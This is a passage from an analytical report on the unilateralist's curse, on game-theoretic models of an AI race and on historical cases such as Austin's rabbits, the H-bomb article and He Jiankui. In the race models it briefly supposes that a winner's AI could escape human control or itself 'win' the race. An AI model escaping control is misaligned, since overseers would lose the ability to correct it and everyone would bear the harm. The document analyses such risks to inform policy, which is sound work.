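For projects worth −1, the threshold prevents a mistake in 41 cases out of 100, but it also makes the group miss a project worth +1 in about 6 more cases out of 100. If the two kinds of project are equally common, the threshold does more good than harm. The group misses projects with smaller benefits more often, including nearly a quarter of those worth +0.5, but a really good project is still very likely to go ahead.

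These thresholds depend on the assumption that projects are worth zero on average. Someone who starts out confident that AI will bring enormous benefits would set a lower threshold, and someone who expects disaster would set a higher one, so the correction can't settle an argument between them. The economist Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions cannot disagree. Bostrom and colleagues mention this result but doubt that it helps much in practice, partly because people don't start with the same beliefs.

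Bostrom and colleagues also conclude that applying the method exactly would often be infeasible. An actor usually has to know or guess how many others could proceed, people have limited powers of computation, and the value of a real project is seldom given as a single number. A rough version is still useful. An actor that finds a project slightly worthwhile, but knows that several others could have done it and chose not to, should probably leave it alone.

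This rough version requires some care when applied to AI, because a developer that has not built something may not have rejected it. It may lack the chips or be three months behind. If one company finishes a powerful model before anyone else, it can infer very little about whether releasing the model is wise from the fact that its rivals have nothing similar. It would learn much more from a rival that had finished a comparable model, tested it and decided not to release it. Developers don't necessarily announce such decisions, so an actor that wants to use this correction first has to find out what the others have rejected.

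### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose the principle of conformity. Under this principle, an actor that wants to serve the common good in a unilateralist situation should reduce its likelihood of acting alone "to a level that *ex ante* would be expected to lift the curse". *Ex ante* means before anyone knows how a project will turn out. The curse is lifted if, when everyone follows the principle, the group no longer has a built-in tendency to carry out too many projects.

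Actors can follow the principle by sharing their data and reasoning before deciding, by privately raising their thresholds as described above, or by leaving the decision to a vote or another authority. In the last case, an actor can still believe the project is good, as long as it doesn't act on that belief alone.

The principle of conformity restrains only actors who would impose an outcome on everyone else. A developer that declines to build AI imposes nothing on the others as long as they remain free to build it. So if four developers are racing ahead and a fifth thinks the race is harmful, the principle gives the fifth no reason to join.

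Bostrom and colleagues claim only that there is a *prima facie* case for the principle, one that other considerations could outweigh. If a group is already too timid, making each member more cautious will make matters worse. They discuss this possibility because many admired historical figures acted against the majority opinion of their time.

### Would rational actors still make the mistake?

The numbers in the first table apply to naive actors. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online post about the game theory of the problem, criticizes informal discussions for usually leaving this out. It accepts Bostrom and colleagues' formal result and acknowledges that they discuss the rational case themselves. It objects to treating the curse as a law about any group of well-meaning actors.

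It uses an example from the original paper, in which scientists have accidentally created a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences or help somebody make a weapon. Any one of the scientists can publish. Each starts out thinking that publication is equally likely to be good or bad, then forms a private impression that is right more often than not.

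Suppose five scientists each form an impression of whether publication would be good. Their impressions are right 75% of the time, and each plans to publish if hers is favourable. One of them has a favourable impression. Her decision matters only if the other four stay silent, which would mean that all four had unfavourable impressions. With one favourable impression and four unfavourable ones, the chance that publication is good is less than 4%. She should therefore stay silent, and so should anyone else in her position. This makes acting on one's own impression unstable among rational people, since each would do better to depart from it.

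But if every scientist reasons this way and stays silent whatever her impression, the silence of the other four is no longer evidence. She then has only her own impression to rely on, which favours publishing. The post's solution is for each scientist to publish only some of the time when her impression is favourable. With fifteen scientists who are right 75% of the time, and who would publish if they thought it more likely than not to be good, each should publish with a probability of about 15% when her impression is favourable.

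In this example, fifteen naive scientists would publish a harmful discovery 98.7% of the time, and fifteen rational ones would do so about 43% of the time. Adding more rational scientists barely changes this figure, which settles at around 42%. However, the rational scientists would also fail to publish a beneficial discovery about 18% of the time, which naive scientists would almost never do. If the rational scientists required 70% confidence before publishing, a very large group would publish a harmful discovery only 12% of the time, but it would also suppress a beneficial one 69% of the time.

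The post limits the strongest form of the result, in which the chance of a mistake approaches 100%, to naive actors. But it describes rational actors as "still rather lousy". A majority vote among the same fifteen scientists would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

The reasoning comes from research on juries. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) examines juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote matters only if all the others have voted guilty, so a rational juror may vote guilty despite private doubts. The paper shows that unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent person. The scientists are in the same position, except that they need unanimity to keep the secret.

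How often rational actors go wrong also depends on how strong their evidence can be. *A Bayesian model of voting in juries* (2002) proves that the probability of a mistake falls to zero as the group grows, unless the decision requires unanimity and there is a limit to how strongly any one person's evidence can favour one side. Both conditions hold for the scientists, whose favourable impressions are never more than 75% reliable. Bostrom and colleagues' model has no such limit, since an estimate can be as high as +5, which is very strong evidence. A very large group of rational actors could then do well by waiting for an extreme estimate. The post's figure of 42% is therefore specific to its example and not a general limit on what rational actors can achieve.

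*Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) considers identical actors who share a goal and cannot communicate. If they all follow the best common strategy, none of them can improve the outcome by changing strategy alone. But if that strategy involves acting at random, as it does for the scientists, one actor can stop randomising without making the expected outcome worse. A single scientist could publish every time her impression was favourable and do no damage on average, provided the others kept to the common strategy, but if several did this, the curse would return.

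The evidence is mixed on whether real people correct for the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes an optimistic case, citing a study of US federal auctions in which companies bid much as the theory recommends. The best direct evidence is less encouraging. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) report eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, lawyers, judges and AI researchers. Some participants responded to imagined scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. Everyone who could impose an event had the same goal but different information about whether the event would serve it. People behaved almost exactly like the naive agents in the model, often going ahead when their own information made the event look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more.

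Lewis and colleagues also found that people disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad result and sometimes declined to impose events that looked good. This reluctance was usually too weak to prevent the curse, but it reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

There are few frontier AI developers, and many of them say the stakes are enormous, so the curse may be weaker among them than the first table suggests. But the reluctance depends on feeling solely responsible, and someone who believes a rival would have built the same thing anyway has less reason to feel that way. The many-actors premise could therefore make the curse worse by removing one of the few things that limit it.

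### Where later checks catch the mistake

Stuart Armstrong also published a reply to the 2016 paper. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), he agrees with the theory, which he says "has the advantage of being true", but questions how often it matters in practice. He observes that many cities could probably afford to release sulfate aerosols, but it seems very unlikely that one of them would cool the planet over the objections of the rest of the world. Countries would negotiate, as they do over pollution, and in the process share information and compare their estimates.

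Other institutions make individual mistakes fairly harmless. Armstrong imagines a researcher who uses a computer to search for malaria drugs and finds a promising molecule that may have side effects. Because other researchers are running similar searches, the discoverer may well be the most optimistic of many. Armstrong thinks the researcher should pass the molecule on anyway, because later stages of drug development exist to find side effects. If those stages stop 95% of harmful molecules, twenty naive researchers would forward a harmful molecule 96.8% of the time but cause harm less than 5% of the time. Similarly, most entrepreneurs are too optimistic about their own companies, but society benefits from letting them try.

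Armstrong doesn't limit the curse to people who reason badly, as the online post does. He argues that naive people can safely stay that way when somebody else will check their work. An actor needs to correct its own estimate mainly when its decision is the last one before the consequences occur.

He identifies three areas where society is poorly prepared to provide checks. One is small risks of extreme disaster, because such disasters are so rare that institutions have little experience of them. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous to study them. When critics challenged it, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, which might be good enough for ordinary research but not for an experiment that could start a pandemic. People also have so little data that they must rely on theoretical models, which makes their estimates differ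 more widely. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, wider errors make the curse worse.

The second area is industries that governments regulate badly. In the 1920s, no government was equipped to stop companies from putting lead in petrol. The third is new technology, which usually arrives before any rules for it. Armstrong worries most about large companies, because they can release a product to a huge number of people at once. If the product is popular but harms some of them, governments may find it very hard to take away.

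Armstrong named future AI as an example of all three at once. He explicitly excluded the AI of 2016, but today's frontier models fit his description much better. Some governments now require safety frameworks, which are a partial check, but the developer still makes most of the decisions.

His argument also implies that a developer needs more caution before steps that are harder to reverse. A company that mistakenly trains a dangerous model can still discover the danger in testing and decide not to release it, provided the model does no harm inside the company first. Releasing the model through the company's own servers is partly reversible, but publishing the weights is irreversible, so a developer about to publish them has the strongest reason to ask why others with comparable models have kept their weights private.

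## Whether having many actors makes the outcome inevitable

In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, the chance that somebody carries out a harmful project rises towards 1 as the number of capable actors grows. This can look like a mathematical proof of the inevitability claim. But the result holds only under certain conditions, and having many actors doesn't guarantee any of them:

- Every added actor has some chance of going ahead, and this chance doesn't shrink towards zero as more actors join.
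- The actors' errors are at least partly independent.
- The actors don't become more cautious as their number grows.
- One actor can complete the project without help.

A large enough group will almost certainly include somebody who proceeds if all of these conditions hold, but if one fails, the chance that somebody proceeds can stay well below 1 however many actors there are. The figures below for danger, correlation, caution and time are this report's own calculations extending the model, not figures from Bostrom and colleagues' paper.

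### A premise or a prediction?

Suppose an adviser tells a minister that some government will always spray aerosols to cool the planet. If the adviser starts by assuming this, the conclusion that spraying is inevitable just restates the assumption. Having twenty capable governments adds no support, since the same assumption would give the same conclusion with two.

The adviser may instead be making a prediction. In that case the number of governments matters, but so do the chance that each one misjudges the project, the evidence they share, and what they would do if they learned that the others had declined. The adviser needs evidence about all of these, which the model can't provide because it only calculates the group's chance of a mistake from an estimate of each member's chance. It would be circular to defend that estimate by saying that somebody always proceeds.

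One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would change the adviser's mind. Suppose all twenty governments signed a treaty and let inspectors into their airbases. An adviser who then thought spraying less likely was making a prediction. One who replied that somebody would cheat under any treaty or inspections holds a much stronger belief, which the number of governments does not support.

People in the AI debate often don't make clear which they mean. The journalist Garrison Lovely, writing in Obsolete, describes the reasoning inside AI companies as "if we don't, someone else will", and will do it less responsibly. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online post by a philosophy teacher, quotes a blunter version from Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates: "there is no pause button". Ash gives reasons, including the difficulty of enforcing a treaty, so his claim is at least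 partly a prediction that evidence could count against.

### How clear the danger is

A very harmful project looks worthwhile only to an actor that makes a rare, large error, so it needs many more actors before one of them is likely to go ahead. If each actor has a chance p of wrongly proceeding, the number needed for an even chance that somebody does is:

N = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

With independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier tables, this gives:

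| True value (V*) | Chance that one actor wrongly proceeds | Actors needed for an even chance that somebody does |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15.9% | about 4 |
| −2 | 2.3% | about 30 |
| −3 | 0.13% | about 513 |
| −4 | 0.003% | about 22,000 |

A project worth −3 needs more than a hundred times as many actors as one worth −1 to be equally likely to go ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Few of them could have built it. If all 72 could, and their errors in judging a project's value were independent, at least one would almost certainly go ahead with a project worth −1, but there would be only about a 9% chance of any going ahead with a project worth −3.

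It is hard to say which row describes AI, because the table measures harm relative to the size of people's errors. If better evidence halved the errors, a project in the first row would move to the second, and it would take 30 actors instead of 4 to create an even chance of the project going ahead. Research that makes the danger clearer can make a harmful project much less likely even if the number of actors stays the same.

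The table also assumes that every actor tries to judge the project and that their judgments differ only by chance. But several of the 72 programmes belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. Someone who ignores the evidence may proceed whatever the project's true value, and one such actor is enough if they have the means. The case for inevitability then depends much more on who the actors are than on how many there are.

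### When actors share their mistakes

Twenty governments that all rely on the same faulty climate model will tend to make the same mistake. If their errors are identical, either all of them spray or none does, and the group is no more likely to go wrong than a single government.

Real groups usually fall somewhere in between. Suppose that each government's error has two parts, one that it shares with all the others and one of its own, and that both parts vary by the same amount. The errors then have a correlation of 0.5. For a project worth −1, the chance that at least one government sprays is:

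| Number of actors | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.8% | 41% | 15.9% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 65% | 15.9% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 84% | 15.9% |

AI developers have a great deal in common. In *On Inevitability*, Fernando Borretti points out that the same small set of people moves between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that companies across the industry have changed methods at the same times. They were all scaling up pretraining until about 2023, and have since shifted their focus to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Borretti asks how something so centralised could be inevitable. People who have worked together and use the same methods probably share some blind spots, so counting their companies as separate judges overstates the risk that one of them will go wrong alone.

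However, these people disagree about whether to pause, slow down or carry on, so their errors are unlikely to be identical. Correlation also has a drawback that the table doesn't show. Each government still wrongly decides to spray 15.9% of the time, but several are more likely to do so together. The group is then less likely to get a warning from a careful government when it most needs one.

In the middle column, the chance rises slowly towards 1. It keeps rising because each government's own part of the error has no upper limit. Even if the shared evidence makes spraying look terrible, a large enough group will include a government whose own error outweighs it.

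As the number of actors grows, the chance that somebody proceeds levels off below 1 only if there are conditions in which nobody would. This follows from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's result about exchangeable actors, meaning actors alike enough that swapping any two leaves all the probabilities unchanged. He showed that we can treat such a group as if chance first set the conditions everyone faces and each actor then decided independently under them. If those conditions give each actor even a small chance of proceeding, a large enough group will almost certainly include one who does. The chance that somebody proceeds therefore approaches one minus the probability of conditions in which nobody would.

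Suppose there is a 30% chance that an early trial of aerosols causes such severe crop failures that no government ever considers spraying again. The chance that somebody goes ahead with full-scale cooling then cannot exceed 70%, however many governments there are. With AI, an alarming accident might have the same effect, as might an agreement that every capable actor had strong reasons to keep. A defender of the inevitability claim has to argue that such conditions are impossible or extremely unlikely, and counting actors doesn't help to settle that because it depends on politics and human behaviour.

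### Cautious actors and projects that need help

The risk need not grow with the number of actors if they raise their thresholds as the group grows. For a project worth −1, five governments would together be no more likely to make a mistake than one naive government if each sprayed only when its estimate was above 0.83. The threshold would be 1.38 with twenty governments and 1.92 with a hundred. At least one of the twenty would still go ahead with a project worth +1 more than 99.9% of the time.

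A fairly small increase in caution can offset a large increase in the number of actors, at least if their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. But the participants in Lewis and colleagues' experiments mostly behaved like naive actors, so in practice the risk may well grow with the size of the group unless somebody persuades its members to be more cautious.

The model also assumes that one government can cool the planet by itself. If it took two willing governments out of five, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 57.8% to 18%. But with twenty governments, that chance would rise to 85%, because a larger group is more likely to include at least two that are willing.

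A stronger check is a supplier that nobody can replace. If every government had to buy its aerosols from the same factory, and there was a 30% chance that the factory would refuse them all, the chance of cooling could never exceed 70%. The supply of AI chips is a little like this, since a large share of them come from Taiwan. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that improved algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, on widely accessible hardware. If so, control over the chip supply could delay a project for years without preventing it forever.

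### "Eventually" and "soon"

The argument can rely on time as well as on the number of actors. Even if nobody proceeds this year, somebody may next year or the year after. Borretti objects that "inevitable" covers the whole future of humanity, over which "almost anything will happen", and that people wrongly conclude from this that they might as well build the thing now.

To test his charge, suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody sprays this year. What happens later depends on how that chance changes in the years when nobody has yet sprayed:

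| Yearly chance that somebody proceeds | Chance within ten years | Chance ever |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every year | 65% | approaches 100% |
| 10%, then a half, a third, a quarter of that, and so on | 26% | approaches 100%, but takes about 530 years to reach 50% |
| 10%, halving every year | 19% | 19% |

The first year is the same in every row, so an observer in that year couldn't tell which future to expect. In the middle row, the cooling is certain to happen eventually, but people living today would probably never see it. To argue from that certainty that action is needed this decade would be to make the mistake Borretti describes.

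Borretti nevertheless concedes more than he needs to, because an event that remains possible every year can still fail to happen, even given unlimited time, as the last row shows. If the yearly chance starts at 10% and halves each year, the total risk over unlimited time is about the same as over two years at a constant 10%. A long future makes an event certain only if its yearly chance stays high enough for long enough.

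But someone who can defend a constant 10% yearly chance can reasonably say that the event will probably happen fairly soon, since the cumulative chance reaches 65% in ten years and 88% in twenty. Borretti's charge therefore applies to people who rely on the length of the future without giving a reason why the yearly chance would not fall.

The yearly chance that someone builds advanced AI could rise or fall. *Against racing to AGI* argues that better algorithms and hardware will eventually let developers push beyond today's frontier without big data centres, which would make each year more dangerous than the last if nothing else changed. But clearer evidence of danger, new laws or safer ways of getting the same benefits could reduce the chance. A constant rate also assumes that each actor decides more or less afresh every year. A government that has considered and rejected spraying nine times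 is probably less likely than average to approve it the tenth time.

### Mistakes and conflicts of interest

The unilateralist's curse concerns mistakes about the common good, but some AI developers and governments may knowingly put their own profits, security or power first. The formula for the chance that at least one actor proceeds still applies, whatever their reasons, provided they decide independently. Suppose each of five governments would gain a private benefit worth 1 from spraying, perhaps because its own companies make the aerosols, and adds this to its estimate of the public value. If the true public value is −1, each government now sprays half the time, and the chance that at least one does rises from 57.8% to 97%. If the private benefit were worth 3, a single government acting alone would spray almost 98% of the time, so strong interests can make a harmful project nearly certain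 even without many actors.

Bostrom and colleagues' advice is less useful here, since humility won't restrain an actor that knows the harm and expects others to bear it. Other actors' restraint also becomes harder to interpret. A company whose rivals have not released a certain kind of model should ask whether they thought it dangerous or merely unprofitable.

A company's interests can conflict with the public's even when an extreme disaster would kill its owners along with everyone else, because each company bears only part of the harm it adds. Suppose ten companies each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each would accept an extra 1% risk for the sake of its profits, but would give up those profits to avoid a 10% risk. All ten go ahead, though each would prefer that none did. No company has misjudged anything. To avoid this outcome, they need a rule that binds all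 of them.

It can be hard to tell whether a developer feels trapped by competition or thinks the risk is low. One clue is whether it supports limits on all developers, which a company that feels trapped should welcome but one that considers its work good for the world has little reason to want. Amodei's proposal for laws on the pace of development suggests that at least one leading developer sees competition as part of the problem. Opposition to such laws is weaker evidence of what a company believes, because it may think AI is safe or may expect to gain more than it loses even if AI isn't.

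Interests also tend to change for many actors at once, so an outcome that depends on shared incentives is certain only if those incentives last. If a new law made every government pay for the damage its spraying caused, the private benefit could disappear for all of them, and each one's chance of spraying would then fall back to 15.9%.

### Are the incentives really those of a race?

In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (AI Impacts), Grace (2026) argues that the speed of AI development doesn't prove that the incentives favour speed, though people often cite it as proof. She imagines chess champions playing aggressively at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their play doesn't make the event a chess tournament, and any of them who want a prize are making a mistake. Similarly, companies may be rushing to build AI even though rushing is bad for them.

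In her main image, taken from the story of Troy, several cities are each hurrying to pull a huge wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can get one. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers. A city can't conclude that pulling in a horse is wise just because other cities are doing it.

Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the race to justify both giving up on coordination and moving fast despite great harm to others. Both justifications require the incentives to favour racing. If rivals are only mistaken about their interests, they might change course when somebody points out the mistake.

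In an earlier article for Time, Grace argued that the incentives in an AI race could differ from those in an ordinary arms race. A country can hope to win an arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing would be the losing move. She added that the best strategy also depends on how much a slower pace improves safety, how bad it is to come second, and how others respond.

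*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* turns this idea into a simple calculation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. The post compares this with a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter does better by hunting the stag if the other will, and a rabbit otherwise.

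In the post's model, two countries can either pause or race to build superintelligence. Let W be the value of winning safely, D the size of the loss if the winner's AI escapes control, and q the probability of that happening. If its rival pauses, a country that races can expect (1 − q)W − qD, while a country that pauses gets zero. Racing against a paused rival is therefore a mistake if:

q > W / (W + D)

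If losing control would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the incentives stop being a prisoner's dilemma once the risk of losing control passes 10%. The threshold is 50% only if losing control would be exactly as bad as winning would be good. This answers Ash's argument that mutual restraint requires a chance of doom "well north of 50%". The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the other country, because a country won't lose to a rival that has paused.

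The result depends on how highly leaders value winning. A reader of the post objects that a leader might see fast AI progress as the difference between dying of old age and living more or less forever. Such a leader might accept a considerable risk of disaster and race alone.

Grace's argument also doesn't fully answer the inevitability claim. If capable actors are rushing because they have misjudged their interests, somebody may well build dangerous AI even though nobody benefits. The argument removes one reason to think that they *must* go ahead, and makes persuasion more promising, but it doesn't show that persuasion will succeed in time.

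### How expecting a race can start one

In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this structure a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than a prisoner's dilemma does. The race then has two stable outcomes, both countries pausing or both racing, because in either case neither country gains by switching alone.

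The post's model can show how much depends on expectations. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing to the other country costs 1, losing control of AI costs 9, and the chance of losing control is 20% if anybody races. One country's average results are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 0 | −2.6 |
| Country races | −1.0 | −1.8 |

The country should race if it thinks its rival is more than about 56% likely to race, and pause if it thinks the likelihood is lower. Two countries that each put the likelihood at 40% will both pause, while two that each put it at 60% will both race, even though the technology, the risks and the countries' goals are the same in both cases. In the second case, each country's fear that the other will race proves correct because both acted on it.

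More actors make this harder to avoid. In the same example, a country should pause only if it is at least 44% confident that nobody else will race. One rival that is 95% likely to hold back meets that threshold. With nineteen such rivals deciding independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 38%, so the country should race, assuming that several racing rivals are no worse than one. A large group can therefore end up racing even though each member is very probably willing to wait. Here, adding actors makes each country less confident that all the others will wait, and reliable information about what the others are doing could restore some of that confidence.

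Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a more detailed model of two states. In their model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a pause carries none, and the state that is ahead is more likely to win. Putting two equally capable states into their formulas, with a winner who takes everything and little uncertainty about the technology, gives these results:

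- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, racing is the only stable outcome.
- If it is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.
- If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each state should pause even if the other races.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the lower limit of that range falls from 1.6 to 0.8, so a race is unavoidable in fewer cases. Roussel and colleagues also describe an uneven case, in which the leading state would rationally pause but the trailing state races in the hope of overtaking it. Trust would not solve that problem, since the trailing state would race even if it were certain that the leader had stopped. The researchers expect that adding more states would leave less room for a pause, though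 they have not modelled this.

There is some experimental evidence that people respond to rivals more than to risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

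Participants chose the unsafe option about as often with a maximum risk of 60% as with 90%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. But they were more likely to choose it just after their opponent had done so. Those who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons and made them after their original hypotheses failed. The setback affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people would behave if one player's recklessness could ruin both. It does suggest that people who see a rival choose the unsafe option may do the same even when the danger is high.

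*Against racing to AGI* applies this reasoning to the United States and China. It argues that no actor is guaranteed to race, and that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race by convincing it that racing is necessary or that mutual restraint is impossible. Racing could then become a "self-fulfilling prophecy". The paper, published in July 2025, cited several signs that no real race had begun: governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models had published weights.

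As of October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still found it far from clear that China was trying to reach superintelligence first, at least from its public words and actions. It also noted that the United States had allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd in an all-out race. But it warned that China might feel compelled to race if the belief that a race was under way became widespread. Chinese officials have some reason to believe this, since a US congressional commission recommended in 2024 that the government start a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

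Part of the expectation may come from people who benefit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, and using it to argue for lighter regulation and military partnerships, among other things. The article acknowledges that some who tell this story sincerely believe it. The companies' motives don't make the story false, but they are a reason to look for evidence from China itself before treating its determination to race as fact.

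The premise can also become true because people believe it. If the people best placed to organise restraint assume that it can't work, nobody will organise it, and their assumption will look correct. Borretti observes that people convinced superintelligence is coming put all their effort into building it first or making it safe, and never consider preventing it. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, makes a similar complaint. He thought of simply not building it after a 12-week course on AI safety, then found that others had written much the same thing years earlier without making it part of the general discussion.

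A country can still be right to expect a rival to race. Some rivals may have already decided to, and a country that ignored this could do very badly. *Against racing to AGI* deliberately takes no position on what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless, on the grounds that such certainty is unrealistic. But in the example above, a country needs to be only 56% sure before racing becomes its better choice, so the lack of certainty doesn't settle the dispute. The answer depends on how good the evidence about the rival is, and on whether the country's own behaviour helped to produce that evidence.

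## What happened in past cases where any one actor could proceed

Past cases can help show whether another actor will step in, since that depends partly on how people behave. In each case below, one person or a small group could do something that would affect many others. Sometimes somebody went ahead, and sometimes everyone held back, at least for a while. The hardest thing to establish is whether somebody else would have acted if the first mover had declined.

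### Thomas Austin's rabbits

In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in south-eastern Australia, had rabbits sent from England so he could hunt them on his estate. By one account, he said a few rabbits "could do little harm". Within three years he had thousands. They spread across the continent at about 100 km a year, the fastest rate recorded for an introduced mammal. The National Museum of Australia puts their number at 600 million by the late 1940s, and they still cost Australian farming about $200 million a year.

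Bostrom and colleagues use Austin as an example of unilateral action that clearly turned out badly. But *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) cites records of more than 90 earlier importations of rabbits to the mainland, beginning with five that arrived with the first British settlers in 1788. At least 30% of the records describe releases into the wild. Most of these rabbits were domestic animals, often tame or floppy-eared, and they died out or did not spread.

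Austin's shipment included wild rabbits. Alves and colleagues compared DNA from 187 rabbits and found that 57 of the 62 from mainland Australia belonged to one genetic group, which stretched over thousands of kilometres. The group's closest British relatives lived in south-west England, where Austin's family had caught his wild rabbits.

This case fits the unilateralist's curse only loosely. In the model, one optimist acts after everyone else has decided against it, but in Australia people had been releasing rabbits for seventy years, apparently sharing Austin's belief that they were harmless. Looking at what they had done would have reassured him. Their releases were poor evidence about his own, though, because he was releasing a different kind of rabbit.

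Somebody else would probably have brought in wild rabbits eventually. Another landowner, Thomas Holt, imported rabbits for sport, according to the Australian National University. *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* records that settlers released wild rabbits in two parts of New Zealand in the late 1850s. But Alves and colleagues found records of only one release of wild rabbits on the Australian mainland, which was Austin's. Wild rabbits were also hard to obtain, and a relative recalled that the family had caught six "only with great difficulty". Without Austin, the invasion might have come years later. In the University of Cambridge's *DNA profiling solves Australian rabbit plague puzzle*, Alves rightly says the case is a reminder of how much damage one person can do, but stopping Austin might not have protected Australia for long.

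### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 The Progressive, a small left-wing American magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Bostrom and colleagues write that probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and that each had chosen to keep it secret. Anyone counting capable actors would have missed Howard Morland, a freelance journalist who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He worked out the design in about six months from public sources and interviews.

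The editors believed that secrecy allowed a small security elite to decide nuclear policy without proper scrutiny. They thought ending that secrecy was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb. George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had seen a draft, urged them not to publish, and so did government officials. When the editors refused, the government went to court.

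The judge, Robert Warren, blocked publication after comparing the two mistakes he could make. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* reports his view that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, while wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

The secret came out anyway. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, described a design in a letter to another senator. Time's *Printing atomic "secrets"* reports that the Madison Press Connection, a newspaper with a circulation of 11,398, rushed out a special edition containing Hansen's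 letter. The government gave up, and The Progressive published Morland's article in November.

This is the case where others most clearly stepped in, but they weren't acting independently. The physicists and Hansen wrote their letters because of the court case, and the physicists complained that the government's evidence had in effect confirmed Morland's design. The government's attempt to stop one publisher drew in several more. Before the dispute, Rathjens had for years challenged his students to design a hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. If The Progressive had never commissioned the article, the secret might have lasted much longer.

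Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication did more harm than good. A country also needs more than a description to build a hydrogen bomb, because setting one off requires a working atomic bomb.

### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had altered when they were embryos. He had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR. The Associated Press' *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018) reports that CRISPR is so cheap and easy to use that scientists had worried about such an experiment almost since the tool was invented. Many laboratories could have edited an embryo, but a birth also required a fertility clinic and willing parents.

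He Jiankui wanted to make the children resistant to HIV by disabling the gene CCR5. Their fathers had HIV, but doctors already had reliable ways to stop it passing to a child. Marchione, who reported the births for the Associated Press, notes that people without a normal CCR5 gene face a higher risk of some other infections, including West Nile virus. One of the twins had only one of her two copies of the gene altered, so she faced the risks of the procedure and gained almost no protection from HIV.

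Several scientists raised objections with He Jiankui. Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'*, reports that about sixty people outside the study knew or suspected what he was doing. Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford, says he discouraged the plan early on. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford doctor, spent at least half an hour telling him why it was wrong, not knowing that the trial had already begun. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello wrote back to him after hearing about the pregnancy: "I just don't see why you are doing this."

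The usual remedy for the curse is to imagine that everyone else has looked at the project and declined. Several experts told He Jiankui directly that they were against his project, and he went ahead anyway. Some people supported him, including his doctoral adviser, Michael Deem. He may also have had commercial motives. Cohen describes him discussing a gene-editing clinic with a fertility doctor and seeking investors for a "genetic medical tourism" company. The case therefore mixes bad judgment with private interest, which the model of Bostrom and colleagues separates.

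He Jiankui also presented human germline editing, which makes changes that children can inherit, as inevitable. In July 2017, he told a conference that it was "going to happen in the near future". He urged everyone to go slowly, but did not mention that his own trial was already under way.

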